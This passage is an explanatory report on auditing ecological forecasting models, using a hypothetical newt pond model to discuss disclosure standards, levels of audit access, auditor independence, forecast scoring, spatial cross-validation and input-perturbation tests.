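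The convention also has a label for whether a prediction includes observation error. In the pond example, the label distinguishes the chance that newts are present from the chance that a surveyor will find them. An auditor who confuses the two could count newts that the surveyors missed as the model's error.

Known limits include the assumptions the forecast depends on. Zurell and colleagues list several that modellers often leave unstated. One is that the species already occupies the places that suit it. If newts are still returning to a valley after a disease outbreak, many suitable ponds there will have none, and the model will learn to give similar ponds low probabilities. Another assumption is that relationships between inputs will stay the same. Modellers who apply a model to the future should also report how far the new conditions lie outside those in the training data. Ammar and colleagues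 ask for separate accuracy figures for different species, habitats and regions, because an average with good results for farm ponds would otherwise hide poor results for garden ponds. They also ask for explicit warnings when someone uses a model outside its tested range.

Last, the auditor needs an archive of forecasts made before anyone knew the outcome. Dietze and colleagues generally do not count a hindcast, in which a model "predicts" a period that has already passed, as a forecast. Their convention is to record both a forecast's start date and its publication date. If a forecast starts in 2022 but was published in 2025, its builders had three years in which the outcome could influence their choices. The builders' claim about the date is weak evidence, so the auditor should look for a copy that a public archive or another outside body received at the time.

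The auditor also needs the complete series of forecasts from every model. If ten models each made five yes-or-no forecasts by tossing a coin, there would be about a 27 percent chance that at least one had a perfect record. An organisation that published only that model's forecasts could appear to be very good at forecasting. The pond model's forecast can't be checked until 2030, so an auditor would have to start with shorter-term forecasts from the same builders, such as those made in 2023 for 2025.

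### How often published models meet the standards

Zurell and colleagues report that in 2019 Araújo and colleagues scored 400 randomly chosen studies that used species distribution models. They rated the data and methods as gold, silver, bronze or deficient, and found 46 percent of the studies deficient in at least one aspect. Many had not tested how uncertain inputs, uncertain model structure or doubtful assumptions affected the results. These gaps in handling uncertainty and limits matter more for a forecast than for a map of the present. One deficiency doesn't make a prediction wrong, though, and the figure is too old to describe today's learned models.

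The assessment measured the quality of the modelling, but ODMAP is a standard for reporting, so a team can complete every field truthfully and still have a poor model. The checklist has more force when someone with power over the result requires it. The International Union for Conservation of Nature, which assesses extinction risk, does not accept results from species distribution models that fall short of its own standards. Ammar and colleagues want journals, funders and the bodies that commission models to enforce documentation standards similarly. A planning authority could make the disclosure file a condition of any contract to buy a model.

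The paper's example of good practice is the British Bat Survey. Volunteers set out sound recorders, a program called BatDetect2 identifies the species, and experts check the results, especially for rare or difficult bats. The survey explains its methods and any updates in annual reports, which shows that a programme built on volunteers' records can document an AI system in some detail. It is an easier case than a forecast, because the survey estimates past population trends and experts can listen to a recording again. One of the paper's authors works for the Bat Conservation Trust, which processes and verifies the survey's data, so the favourable account is not an external audit.

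### What foundation models add

Even if the builders of the pond model document all their own work, the developer of the foundation model behind their embeddings may not disclose its training data. Good scores may then reflect memorisation, as Ammar and colleagues warn. For example, if the training data included maps of newt reserves, the embeddings might encode where known populations are, and the pond model would do well on familiar ponds without having learned anything about newt habitat.

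Ammar and colleagues recommend models with documented training data and tests on data collected after training ended. An auditor can survey new ponds without the developer's help, although fieldwork is slow and expensive. If the model does much worse on those ponds, she has reason to suspect memorisation. She still won't know what it memorised, and a real change in the newt population could produce the same drop in performance.

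A developer may also publish embeddings without the model that made them. An auditor can then test the small model that turns embeddings into newt probabilities, but she can't remove the woodland from a satellite image and see how the embedding changes. She also can't easily tell whether this year's embeddings came from the same model as last year's. If the developer retrains the foundation model, a number in the embedding that used to rise with tree cover might now follow something else, and the small model would still treat it as tree cover.

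Forecasts raise a further difficulty because there are no satellite images of the future. To forecast conditions in 2030, the builders must either use a recent embedding, which assumes that the pond's surroundings will stay much the same, or predict the future embedding with another model. They have to state in the disclosure file which they did, because a forecast that uses a recent embedding may be little more than a map of present conditions.

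In *The black-box future of ecology and conservation*, published in *BioScience* on 15 August 2026, Ivan Jarić and colleagues treat foundation models as one case of a broader dependence on "black boxes". They use the term for any system that the people relying on it cannot independently inspect, evaluate, reproduce or even understand, according to ThePrint's *AI is helping biodiversity research. Scientists can’t see behind the algorithms* (2026). Their examples include satellite products that companies process by undisclosed methods and wildlife trackers that supply an animal's calculated positions but not the raw signals. A forecast can therefore have published code and readable equations but inputs that an auditor cannot check.

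The researchers attribute the secrecy partly to commercial interests, but also argue that some tools have become too complex for users, and sometimes developers, to scrutinise fully. Disclosure would help more with secrecy than with complexity. They recommend comparing proprietary tools with transparent datasets and with other methods, according to the University of Exeter's *Scientists increasingly depend on ‘black-box’ tools they cannot control or fully understand*. An auditor could, for instance, replace the embeddings with field measurements of shade and land cover for a sample of ponds. If the probabilities changed greatly, the builders should explain why, though the auditor would not yet know which version was right.

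### Levels of access

Writers on AI audits use "black box" more narrowly, for a level of access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as the ability to choose inputs, send them to a system and study the outputs. White-box access gives the auditor full access to the system, including its weights and its activations (the internal numbers it computes for each input), and lets her retrain it. Grey-box access gives her some of this internal information. The paper also describes "outside-the-box" access to records of how the developers built and used the system, including code, training data and internal test results. This access can also include help from the developers' technical staff.

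*Black-Box Access* argues that an auditor who can only query a system may miss rare failures because she can't try every input. Her conclusions also depend on the inputs she chooses, and she can't examine the system's parts separately. Developers who know her tests in advance can adjust the outputs for those cases without fixing the underlying fault. White-box access lets her search for failures more efficiently and study the computation that produced them.

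*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit. Querying works for any kind of model, exposes less of the developer's property and gives direct evidence of how the system behaves. The two papers' positions are closer than their titles suggest, since an audit based only on the developer's description would meet neither paper's standard, and a minimum leaves room for stronger access where the context requires it.

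Much of the evidence in *Black-Box Access* comes from language models and image classifiers, which accept an enormous variety of inputs. Some ecological models are far easier to explore by querying. If the pond model has twelve inputs, an auditor can test every pair of inputs at ten values each, keeping the others fixed, with only 6,600 queries for one pond. She could do that in an afternoon on an ordinary computer, although she might miss effects that depend on three or more inputs. A model like ForestCast, which takes in whole tiles of satellite pixels, is closer to the image classifiers, so the argument for white-box access is stronger there.

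An auditor with full access to the weights still needs the records of what people decided. The table matches the levels of access to the main audit tests. "Documents" means the relevant parts of the disclosure file, and "staff" means people who can answer questions about that file.

| Audit test | Question it addresses | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Score archived forecasts against later surveys | Has the model been accurate? | Documents |
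| Check how the builders separated training ponds from test ponds | Is the claimed accuracy inflated? | Documents |
| Retrain the model without a doubtful survey | How much did that survey affect the forecast? | Documents, including data and code |
| Change a pond's shade and run the model again | How does the prediction respond? | Black-box, plus the pond's inputs |
| Divide a prediction among its inputs | Which inputs contributed most? | Black-box for some methods, white-box for others |
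| Fit a probe for forest cover | Do the activations contain information about forest? | Grey-box if the developer supplies the activations, otherwise white-box |
| Change an internal feature and run the model again | Does the prediction depend on that feature? | White-box, or remote tools that can make the change |
| Trace the choice of a setting or threshold | Who decided, and for what reason? | Documents and staff |

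Before testing the model with queries, the auditor should try to reproduce the published probabilities for several ponds. If she can't, she may have the wrong version, different inputs or a fault in her own setup, and she would learn little from her other results about the forecast the planners used.

### Reasons for withholding, and ways around them

The people who hold the records sometimes have good reasons not to publish them, such as protecting a rare species. Builders can publish blurred coordinates instead, but these are of limited use to an auditor. If a pond could be anywhere in a square a kilometre wide, she can't check its distance to the next occupied pond, which was one of the model's inputs. She needs supervised access to the exact locations, or someone who will run her tests on them.

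Data from Indigenous communities require a different kind of permission. Ammar and colleagues recommend following the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) alongside the usual scientific aim of making data easy to find and reuse. They also suggest labels and licences that stay with the data and record the conditions of use. A developer who holds a community's records may have no right to pass them to an auditor, even if the company is willing. The auditor has to ask the community, which may set conditions or refuse. The developer still has to tell the auditor what the data contributed to the model, as far as the community permits.

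Casper and colleagues propose several safeguards for developers who may fear that an audit will leak their trade secrets. A developer can let the auditor test a model remotely while the weights stay on the developer's servers, invite her to work in a secure room on its premises, or bind her to confidentiality by contract. Remote access needs careful design because some measurements of the model's internals could allow her to reconstruct the weights. They therefore suggest letting the developer object to a particular request and having a third party decide whether to allow it.

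Another of its proposals would also suit rare species. The auditor gets a complete mock version of the model and data and uses it to write her tests, which the developer then runs on the real versions. In the pond example, the mock data could contain invented locations in the same format as the true ones. She would receive only the results, perhaps averaged over many ponds, and someone would have to check that they did not reveal any pond's location.

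Each safeguard has a drawback. When the developer runs the tests, it learns what the auditor is looking for and could alter the outputs. The auditor can reduce this risk by mixing the important tests with others, or by having a neutral body hold the model and run them. Visits to a secure room require time and travel, which a company can manage more easily than a residents' group can. Confidentiality agreements should cover the protected data and leave the auditor free to publish her conclusions, including unwelcome ones. She should also publish which access she had and which tests the developer refused, since readers otherwise can't tell whether she looked for problems and found none or had no way to look.

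Some ecological models contain few commercial secrets. A public authority that builds a pond model from public surveys, for example, could publish everything except the newt locations. The company that owns the foundation model usually has a stronger claim to secrecy, but it may never have dealt with the planners, and their contract with the ecological model's builders can't oblige it to admit an auditor. Planners who expect to need that access should arrange it before choosing whose embeddings to use.

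### What makes an auditor independent, and who pays

An outside auditor may still have reasons to judge a forecast leniently. She might hope for more work from the developer, sell it other services or depend on its goodwill for access to the next model. A rival company or a campaign group may have the opposite incentive. The audit report should therefore disclose who funds the auditor, what work she has done or expects to do for the parties, and who chose the tests, because an auditor who only runs tests the developer selected provides little independent judgement.

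Casper and colleagues use financial auditing as a model. In the United States, auditors of listed companies must register with an oversight board and follow common standards. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires them to avoid certain conflicts of interest, and government agencies enforce the rules. Companies still pay their own auditors, however, and the law is meant to limit the pressure this creates, for example by restricting which other services an auditor may sell to the same client.

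The same could work for ecological forecasts if the developer paid and someone else chose the auditor. The contract would have to guarantee the auditor's fee whatever she found. A planning authority could pay instead, but an authority that wants the houses built has its own interest in the result. A fund financed by fees from all applicants would tie the money less closely to any single forecast. Residents and campaign groups can commission audits, and universities sometimes do the work as research, but neither option is dependable when a permit decision is due in six weeks.

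A good disclosure file makes all of these arrangements cheaper. Without one, the auditor might spend most of her budget working out which data and settings the builders used. The builders can record these cheaply as they work, so it is reasonable for them to pay for the file even if someone else pays for the audit.

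## Checking whether the claimed accuracy holds

Even with a good disclosure file, an auditor should score the forecasts before investigating why the model gave a pond a low probability. If the pond model predicts newts no better than the average of past surveys, even a correct account of how it works will explain very little about newts. Scoring is also easier, since it takes only archived forecasts, later surveys and a spreadsheet.

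The builders will usually have reported an accuracy figure, but it may not hold up. *Standards for distribution models in biodiversity assessments*, by Araújo, Anderson and colleagues, reviewed two decades of work and found that modellers had become much better at building models but had improved less at evaluating them.

### Scoring five ponds

The auditor starts with every forecast in the archive, including those from models the builders later dropped. She matches each one to a survey of the same pond for the forecast year. Before she looks at any results, she needs rules for doubtful cases, such as how many visits without newts count as an absence. If she makes the rules afterwards, she can unintentionally push the score up or down. If a developer filled in a pond because the model gave it a low probability of having newts, counting their absence as a success would credit the model with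 a result that its own forecast caused.

A common score for probabilities is the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (1/n) · Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here n is the number of ponds, pᵢ is the forecast probability for pond i, and oᵢ is 1 if surveyors found newts there and 0 if they did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 0.5 scores 0.25.

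| Pond | Forecast | Newts found | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | Yes | 0.01 |
| B | 0.8 | Yes | 0.04 |
| C | 0.7 | No | 0.49 |
| D | 0.3 | No | 0.09 |
| E | 0.2 | No | 0.04 |

The squared errors add up to 0.67, so the Brier score is 0.134. That number means little until the auditor compares it with a baseline forecast. Suppose earlier surveys found newts in 40 percent of the district's ponds. Someone who knew only this would forecast 0.4 everywhere and score 0.24. The model's skill is the share of the baseline's error that it removes:

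Skill = 1 − 0.134/0.24 ≈ 0.44

A skill of 0 means that the model does no better than the baseline, and a negative skill means that it does worse.

Five ponds are weak evidence about the forecast's accuracy, because the result at a single pond can change the verdict. The skill would have been 0.81 if surveyors had found newts at pond C, and −0.27 if they had found none at pond B. Luck could also produce the original result. If the same five probabilities were assigned to the ponds at random, the two occupied ponds would get the two highest one time in ten. The auditor needs many more ponds, and their outcomes should not all have the same cause, because fifty ponds that dried up in the same summer are closer to one independent case than to fifty.

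Some builders report only the AUC, which is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen occupied pond above a randomly chosen empty one. In the example the AUC is a perfect 1, because both occupied ponds rank above all three empty ones. If every forecast is halved, the ranking and the AUC stay the same, but ponds D and E drop to 0.15 and 0.10. Both are then below the planners' 20 percent threshold and become building land. An auditor who cares about a threshold therefore has to check calibration, meaning that newts turn up in about 30 percent of the ponds with a forecast near 0.3, and likewise for other forecast values.

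### Harder baselines, and results by place and species

A constant forecast is easy to beat. A tougher baseline is persistence, which assumes that things will stay as they last were. For example, it predicts that a pond with newts at the last survey will have them at the next.

Over two seasons, PrevisIA's forecasts of the total area cleared had almost no advantage over repeating INPE's figure for the previous season. For the season that ended in July 2025, PrevisIA's forecast was 800 km² too high, while the repeated figure would have been 787 km² too high. For the next season, PrevisIA was off by 2,166 km² and the repeated figure by 2,396 km². Two seasons are a very small sample, however, and the comparison is a little unfair to Imazon, which may not have had INPE's latest figure when it made the forecast. The totals also don't test how well PrevisIA predicts where clearing is likely, which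 is what prosecutors mainly use it for.

A single score for a whole district can also hide a model's failures. Suppose the north and south have the same number of ponds, and newts occupy 80 percent of those in the north and 10 percent of those in the south. A model that gives every northern pond 0.8 and every southern pond 0.1 has a Brier score of 0.125, compared with about 0.248 for a constant forecast of 0.45. Its skill is about 0.49, slightly better than in the five-pond example. But its forecasts are identical for all northern ponds, so they wouldn't help a resident who objects to building beside a particular one. The auditor should therefore calculate the baseline and the model's skill against it separately for each region.

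Accuracy can vary just as much between species. *The practice of prediction* (Pennekamp, Adamson and colleagues, 2017), a review of forecasting in fisheries, epidemiology and other applied fields, describes models for 12 fish species. The models predicted abundance reasonably well, with a correlation above 0.5, for only four species, but successfully predicted whether a fish was present for eight. Anyone relying on such models needs to know which species and which question a reported accuracy refers to.

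### How far ahead the accuracy lasts

Forecasts usually become less accurate further into the future. Pennekamp and colleagues recommend reporting the forecast horizon, which is how far ahead a model can predict while meeting a stated standard of accuracy. Suppose the planners require a skill of at least 0.2, and the builders' archived forecasts have a skill of 0.5 one year ahead, 0.3 two years ahead and 0.1 three years ahead. The horizon is then two years, and a forecast made in 2026 for 2030 is well beyond it. A stricter standard would shorten the horizon, so the builders should not choose the standard after seeing the results.

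Ecological forecasts can be reliable for only a very short time ahead. One of the studies in the review examined 206 time series of fish and marine invertebrates. About 70 percent had some predictable structure, but the average correlation between forecast and outcome was only about 0.39. The researchers concluded that forecasts were feasible one year ahead but not yet reliable two to ten years ahead. Results may differ for newts, and newer methods may do better. Still, an auditor has no reason to assume that a model that forecasts well one year ahead will be useful four years ahead. If the builders have no archived forecasts made four years ahead, the model's accuracy for 2030 is unknown, and they should say so.

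Between the 1980s and 2013, the accuracy of three-day weather forecasts rose from about 80 percent to more than 95 percent, and Pennekamp and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to careful monitoring of past forecasts. Ecologists have had fewer chances to learn this way because many of their datasets come from short, separate studies.

### Test ponds that resemble the training ponds

Few builders have a long archive, so most published accuracy figures come from splitting existing records. In cross-validation, builders divide the records into, say, ten parts, train the model on nine, test it on the tenth, and repeat until every part has served as the test set.

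Such a test can mislead if information about the test cases gets into the training, which is called data leakage. If surveyors visited a pond in 2018 and 2021, for example, one visit might end up in the training data and the other in the test data. Reporting the best score from many trial models as the final accuracy is another form of leakage. *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, 2026) recommends a separate test set for this reason, but acknowledges that ecologists with few data often can't spare one.

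Geography causes a similar problem. Nearby places tend to resemble each other, which statisticians call spatial autocorrelation. Suppose surveyors visited 50 ponds in each of six valleys. If the builders set aside a random tenth of the ponds for testing, each test pond will have about 45 training ponds in its own valley. The model can then score well by learning which valleys have newts, which won't help the planners if they use it in a seventh valley.

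Roberts, Lahoz-Monfort and colleagues (2017) warned that ecologists regularly ignore such structure when they cross-validate, and therefore seriously underestimate their models' errors. The same can happen when records are close in time or come from closely related species.

### The forest biomass maps

In *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models* (2020), Ploton, Mortier and colleagues tested how much a random split can inflate a model's score when predicting forest biomass, the mass of the trees above ground. Two widely used maps of tropical forest carbon both had good accuracy figures, yet they showed opposite regional patterns in central Africa.

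The team took forest inventories from 113 logging concessions in five central African countries, with more than 190,000 plots and 11.8 million trees. They averaged the plots into squares a kilometre wide and kept the 28,225 squares with the most reliable data. They then trained a random forest to predict each square's biomass from nine satellite variables and 27 describing climate, terrain and soil.

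The first test of the model split the squares at random into ten parts. The second split them into 44 geographical clusters, each up to 150 km across. The model then predicted biomass in each cluster from data in the others. This is a form of spatial cross-validation, which keeps test places away from training places. R² is the squared correlation between predicted and measured biomass, so it ranges from 0 for no correlation to 1 for a perfect one.

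| Test | R² | Typical error (tonnes per hectare) |
|---|---|---|
| Random split into ten parts | 0.53 | 56.5 |
| Split into 44 geographical clusters | 0.14 | 77.5 |
| Baseline: always predict the average | None | 82 |

With the random split, the model seemed to account for about half of the variation in biomass, but when whole clusters were held out, its typical error was only about 5 percent smaller than the baseline's.

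In a further test, the team predicted one square at a time and removed all training squares within a chosen distance of it. With none removed, R² was about 0.50. It fell to about 0.15 when the nearest training square was 50 km away, and to almost zero beyond 100 km.

They also trained a second model only on each square's coordinates, and it did about as well as the first. The first model's 36 environmental and satellite variables had therefore added little beyond location. The team could also predict a square's coordinates from these variables, with a typical error of about 25 km. So even without coordinates, the first model could infer a square's rough location and predict a biomass similar to its neighbours'.

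An auditor can apply the coordinates test directly to the pond model. If a model given only each pond's coordinates scores as well as the builders' model, the builders have no grounds for claiming that their score reflects shade or land cover. Ploton and colleagues ran this test on a published world map of nematodes, which are tiny soil worms. The map's makers had reported an R² of 0.86 from a model with 73 predictors and taken it as a sign of strong predictive power, but a model using only coordinates reached 0.80.

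The team argued that maps like the two carbon maps would be no better than filling the gaps by averaging nearby measurements, and that the models behind them could not be trusted in other regions or under future conditions. They did not claim that the two maps were wrong. They could not test the original carbon models because their data were not public, and their own result might have been different with other satellite variables.

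### The objection, and how to choose a test

Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, replied that spatial cross-validation can err in the other direction and underestimate a map's accuracy. It tests a model only in places far from its training data, so if most of the map lies close to that data, the test is harder than making the predictions the map needs.

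To show this, they needed to know the true biomass everywhere in a forest, so they treated an existing biomass map of part of the Amazon as the truth. They drew 500 sample points from it, trained a random forest model on them, and compared each test's error estimate with the model's true error over the whole map. They repeated this 500 times for each of three ways of placing the points.

Ordinary cross-validation estimated accuracy nearly correctly when the points were spread evenly or at random. It overestimated accuracy when the points were clustered, which agrees with what Ploton and colleagues had found. The two spatial methods underestimated accuracy in all three cases, and the underestimate was especially large when every training point within 350 km of a test point was removed.

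The study's preferred remedy is a new probability sample, in which every place on the map has a known, non-zero chance of selection and someone measures what is there at the selected places. This gives an unbiased estimate of the map's accuracy even if some of the new points lie beside old ones. For the pond model, the auditor would draw ponds at random from a list of all ponds in the district and have them surveyed. If the model classified 80 out of 100 correctly, she could be fairly confident that its accuracy across the district was between about 72 and 88 percent. She would have to account for landowners who refuse access, since their ponds would have no chance of selection and might differ from the rest. The sample would also test only how well the model describes ponds today, because nobody can yet survey the ponds of 2030.

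Much of the disagreement is about the purpose of the test. Wadoux and colleagues want to know how accurate a particular map is across its whole area, while Ploton and colleagues want to know whether a model can make predictions for places unlike those in its training data, so they can both be right about the same model. According to Linnenbrink and colleagues, a group including de Bruin, Brus and Wadoux also found in later simulations that spatial cross-validation underestimated accuracy except where the samples were strongly clustered.

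Linnenbrink and colleagues try to settle the matter by matching the test to the prediction task. They reran the Amazon simulation with a wider range of sampling patterns, including one where the model had to predict an entirely new region. For each pattern, they measured the distance from each prediction location to the nearest training point, then split the data so that the test points lay at similar distances from the training points. This gave reliable estimates of accuracy for every pattern except the new region. There, all the cross-validation methods overestimated accuracy, including the spatial method that Wadoux and colleagues had found to underestimate it.

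An auditor can make this comparison roughly with a map and a ruler. Suppose the ponds the planners want to build around are typically 5 km from the nearest surveyed pond, but the typical distance in the model builders' test was 300 metres. Their score then measures accuracy on an easier task, and the auditor should ask for a new test with larger gaps. If the distances match, she has no reason to insist on spatial cross-validation just because it sounds stricter.

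To check a forecast, an auditor also needs a gap in time between the training data and the test data. The builders could train the model on surveys up to 2020 and test it on surveys from 2024, which would at least show how accurate it is four years ahead. But conditions in 2030 may differ from the training data as much as those in a new region would, so the test score could still overstate the forecast's accuracy.

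### Where a score stops applying

A model's average accuracy score may hold for most ponds but not for the one a resident cares about. In *Predicting into unknown space?*, Meyer and Pebesma (2021) developed a way to identify a model's "area of applicability", the places where conditions are similar enough to the training data for the cross-validation score to hold.

The method first puts all the predictors on a common scale by measuring them in standard deviations, a standard deviation being a typical amount of variation among the training ponds. It then multiplies each predictor by a weight that reflects how much the model relies on it. The distance between two ponds a and b is

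d(a, b) = √ Σⱼ [wⱼ · (aⱼ − bⱼ)]²

where aⱼ and bⱼ are the scaled values of predictor j at the two ponds, and wⱼ is its weight. For a new pond k, the auditor finds the most similar training pond and divides the distance to it by d̄, the average distance between all pairs of training ponds. The result is the dissimilarity index:

DIₖ = minᵢ d(k, i) / d̄

Suppose the model gives a weight of 0.8 to isolation, measured as the distance to the next occupied pond, and 0.2 to shade. A new pond differs from the most similar training pond by 3 standard deviations in isolation and 1 in shade. The weighted differences are 2.4 and 0.2, so the overall difference between the two ponds is √(2.4² + 0.2²) ≈ 2.41. If training ponds differ from each other by an average of 1.2 by the same measure, the index is 2.41 / 1.2, or about 2.0.

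To set the threshold, the auditor calculates the index for each training pond, using the nearest training pond from a different part of the cross-validation split, and takes the highest value after excluding outliers. If the threshold is 0.9, the new pond lies far outside the area of applicability. The model's prediction for that pond may still be right, but the builders' accuracy figure is not evidence that it is.

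Meyer and Pebesma tested the method in 972 simulations, in which a random forest predicted an invented variable across Europe. The true error was on average close to the cross-validation error inside the area and considerably larger outside it. In the example they describe in detail, the variable ranged from 0 to 1. Cross-validation gave an error of 0.08, while the true error was 0.07 inside the area and 0.44 outside.

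The area where the error estimate holds depends on how the builders split their data. In a version of the example with clustered samples, random cross-validation gave an error of 0.019, but only for a small area. Spatial cross-validation gave an error of 0.036 for a much larger area. The true errors inside the two areas were 0.022 and 0.046, so both estimates were a little low. Builders who quote the lower error for the entire map are claiming more than their test supports.

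The weights can hide a large difference between ponds. Suppose a pond differs from its nearest training pond by 1 standard deviation in isolation and 3 in shade. Its distance is √(0.8² + 0.6²) = 1.0 and its index is 0.83, just inside the threshold. That result is right if shade matters little to newts. But the weights reflect how much the model relies on each variable, and the model may underrate shade because the surveyors visited few shady ponds. The method would then pass a pond that an ecologist would immediately call unusual.

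The index also compares only the inputs. If a new disease reaches the district by 2030, every pond could still resemble the training ponds even though the relationship between ponds and newts has changed. Within the area, the index is only a rough guide to which predictions are worse. Across the simulations, error estimates based on it accounted for about a fifth of the variation in the true error. A single odd training pond can also be enough to bring a new pond inside the area. Schumacher (2024) addresses this last weakness by counting the similar training points, assuming that predictions improve with their number.

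Builders may cite a model's own uncertainty estimates, which for a random forest often come from the spread among its trees' predictions. Meyer and Pebesma show that this spread need not widen outside the range of the training data, where the trees can all make the same wrong prediction. In their example, the map of the spread did not match the map of true errors, while the dissimilarity index had a correlation of 0.71 with the true errors.

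### Applying these tests to deep models

The main simulations behind this advice, including the 2026 one, used random forests. They support the reasoning about distance and similarity, but they don't show how much a deep model's score would drop. R-bloggers' *Rethinking Validation for Spatial Machine Learning* (2026), an account of a keynote at a conference on machine learning for Earth observation, applies the same reasoning to the whole field, from maps of present conditions to forecasts. It warns against judging a prediction map only by a convenient test sample, because the gap between the observations and the places being predicted is often crucial.

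The evidence on deep ecological models is similar. Gardiner and colleagues note that the advantage of deep species distribution models often fades when test sites are far from training sites. ForestCast's 2025 trial using only past clearing was in effect a baseline, and models with more inputs failed to beat it. An auditor can't learn from either result how inflated a particular model's score is, so she has to run the test herself.

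Deep models also create new ways for test data to leak. If a model reads a satellite image one kilometre wide around each pond, a training pond and a test pond 200 metres apart can share 80 percent of their images. The gap between the two sets has to be wider than the image. Embeddings may also reveal location. If 36 ordinary variables can place a forest square to within about 25 km, a long embedding of a satellite image may well do better. The auditor can check by trying to predict each pond's coordinates from its embedding. If she succeeds, the small model built on those embeddings could be relying on location, and she should compare it with a model that has only the coordinates.

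The area of applicability is harder to calculate for a deep model, because an image has no short list of predictors to weight. One proposal, which Meyer and Pebesma attribute to Janet and colleagues (2019), is to measure distances in the network's learned representation instead. Researchers have also tried using features from a sparse autoencoder. Either way, the auditor would need some access to the model's internals. She would also be assuming that the model represents similar ponds in similar ways, which she has not yet tested.

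### A good score from paintings

A model can score well for reasons that have nothing to do with ecology. In *Paintings predict the distribution of species* (2018), Fourcade and colleagues built species distribution models with predictors taken from paintings, and the models scored well on the usual measures. The study warns modellers against taking standard climate variables from an online database without considering what the species needs, then relying on the score to justify the choice.

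Spatial autocorrelation is a likely explanation. Paintings, like landscapes, have patches where neighbouring points look alike, so a painting laid over a map divides it into regions of colour. If a species lives mainly in one part of the map, some combination of colours will probably match that part, and a flexible model can find that combination.

An auditor can try something similar on the pond model. She replaces the real predictors with smooth random patterns, retrains the model and scores it on the same test ponds. If the random patterns do nearly as well, the original score is no evidence that shade or isolation mattered. If they do much worse, the real predictors contain useful information, but they could still be stand-ins for the true cause. Woodland, for example, might improve the score only because surveyors searched hardest there. The model could then still have a skill of 0.44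 on today's ponds, but its forecasts would go wrong once somebody felled the trees.

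## Testing a model's reasoning by changing its inputs

Suppose the builders of the pond model trained two versions of it. Each gives a pond a suitability score, which is higher when newts are more probable. Model A's score is x, the local temperature. Model B's score is (x + y)/2, where y measures how low the pond lies. Both inputs are standardised, so 0 is the district's average and 1 is one standard deviation warmer (for x) or lower-lying (for y). In this district the lower ponds have always been warmer, and x equals y at every pond surveyed so far.

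The models therefore make the same predictions on all past data, so no accuracy score calculated from those data can distinguish them. Their predictions differ once the climate warms, because warming raises x but does not change elevation.

| Pond | x | y | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pond today | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Warm, low pond today | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average pond after warming of 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

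Any model of the form wx + (1 − w)y would fit the surveys equally well, and the same warming would raise its score by 2w. Since the surveys can't determine w, w may depend on something arbitrary, such as the random weights that training started from.

To find out which model the planners have, an auditor must query it about a pond where x and y differ, but she doesn't need its weights. She still needs field evidence, such as surveys of unusually warm ponds on high ground, to learn which model is right about newts.

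### Response curves, shuffling and removal

The simplest such test is to plot a response curve. The auditor takes one pond, varies one input across its range while holding the others fixed, and plots the forecast. She needs only black-box access and the pond's input values. Model A's curve for temperature has a slope of 1, and model B's has a slope of 0.5.

Builders often publish a single curve averaged over all ponds, which can mislead. If shade raises the forecast in hot ponds and lowers it in cool ones, the average curve may be flat even though the model relies on shade everywhere. *Explainable AI for Biodiversity Monitoring and Ecological Image Analysis* (Bent, Houliston and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Ryo and colleagues in which a model's most important predictors changed from place to place. So the auditor should plot separate curves for the ponds in dispute and mark where the training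 data end. A random forest's curve goes flat beyond the warmest training pond because no tree has a dividing line at higher temperatures, and a reader could mistake the flat stretch for evidence that newts tolerate heat.

Shuffling measures how much a model relies on an input across many ponds. The auditor randomly swaps temperature values among ponds, runs the model again and measures how much its error against the survey results increases. If true suitability equals x, shuffling temperature raises model A's average squared error from 0 to 2 and model B's from 0 to 0.5. Model B gives temperature half as much weight as model A does, but its error rises only a quarter as much, so these increases don't measure an input's share of the reasoning. Shuffling also produces impossible ponds, such as a mountain pond with the temperature of a valley floor, and the model's predictions for those may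 be erratic.

The auditor can instead remove temperature and retrain the model, if she has the data and code. In the example, the retrained model uses elevation in place of temperature and is just as accurate. This shows that past accuracy didn't require temperature, but model A may still use it.

Retraining a model without one of its inputs takes a lot of computation, so people often "remove" the input by setting it to its average. Zbinden, van Tiel and colleagues (2025), in *MaskSDM with Shapley values to improve flexibility, robustness, and explainability*, object that an average is a real value with its own effect on the prediction. Their model, MaskSDM, predicts where 12,738 plant species occur. During training they replaced random inputs with a "missing" marker, so the model learned to predict from the rest. They then compared three ways of leaving inputs out. The scores below are AUCs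 in percent, where guessing gives 50.

| Inputs left in | Others set to average | MaskSDM | Model retrained on these inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average temperature | 67.4 | 81.2 | 82.2 |
| Longitude and latitude | 74.7 | 90.7 | 91.5 |
| 19 climate variables | 84.3 | 91.8 | 91.8 |
| All inputs | 92.4 | 92.6 | 92.4 |

An auditor who used averages would have concluded that location alone predicts plants rather poorly, but a model trained only on location came within a point of the full model. The shortcut's error was largest in the case an auditor would most want to know about, because a model that needs only coordinates may have learned little ecology.

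### Paired cases

A planner or landowner usually cares about one change at one place. The auditor can give the model two descriptions of the same pond, one as it is and one with that change, and compare the forecasts. She needs to know which inputs change together. If a developer cuts down the wood beside a pond, the pond gets less shade, the land-cover class changes and the water warms. Changing only the shade input would not describe the pond after the trees are gone.

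An auditor can also start from the result and look for the smallest input change that would alter it. This is useful to a farm owner who wants to know what would lower the farm's high risk rating for clearing. But several small changes would usually lower it, so whoever chooses which one to report can make the model look sensible or absurd. Some changes are also useless to the owner, such as moving the farm further from a river.

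Zhou, Aghakishiyeva and colleagues (2025), in *On Thin Ice*, ran paired tests on a model that finds harbour seals in drone photographs of Glacier Bay National Park. In one photograph, the model detected a seal with a confidence of 1.00. The detection disappeared when the researchers covered the seal's body or replaced it with noise, and confidence fell to 0.77 when they blurred the seal. Across 76 test images, covering the seals suppressed 97 percent of detections, replacing them with noise suppressed 80 percent, and blurring them suppressed 21 percent.

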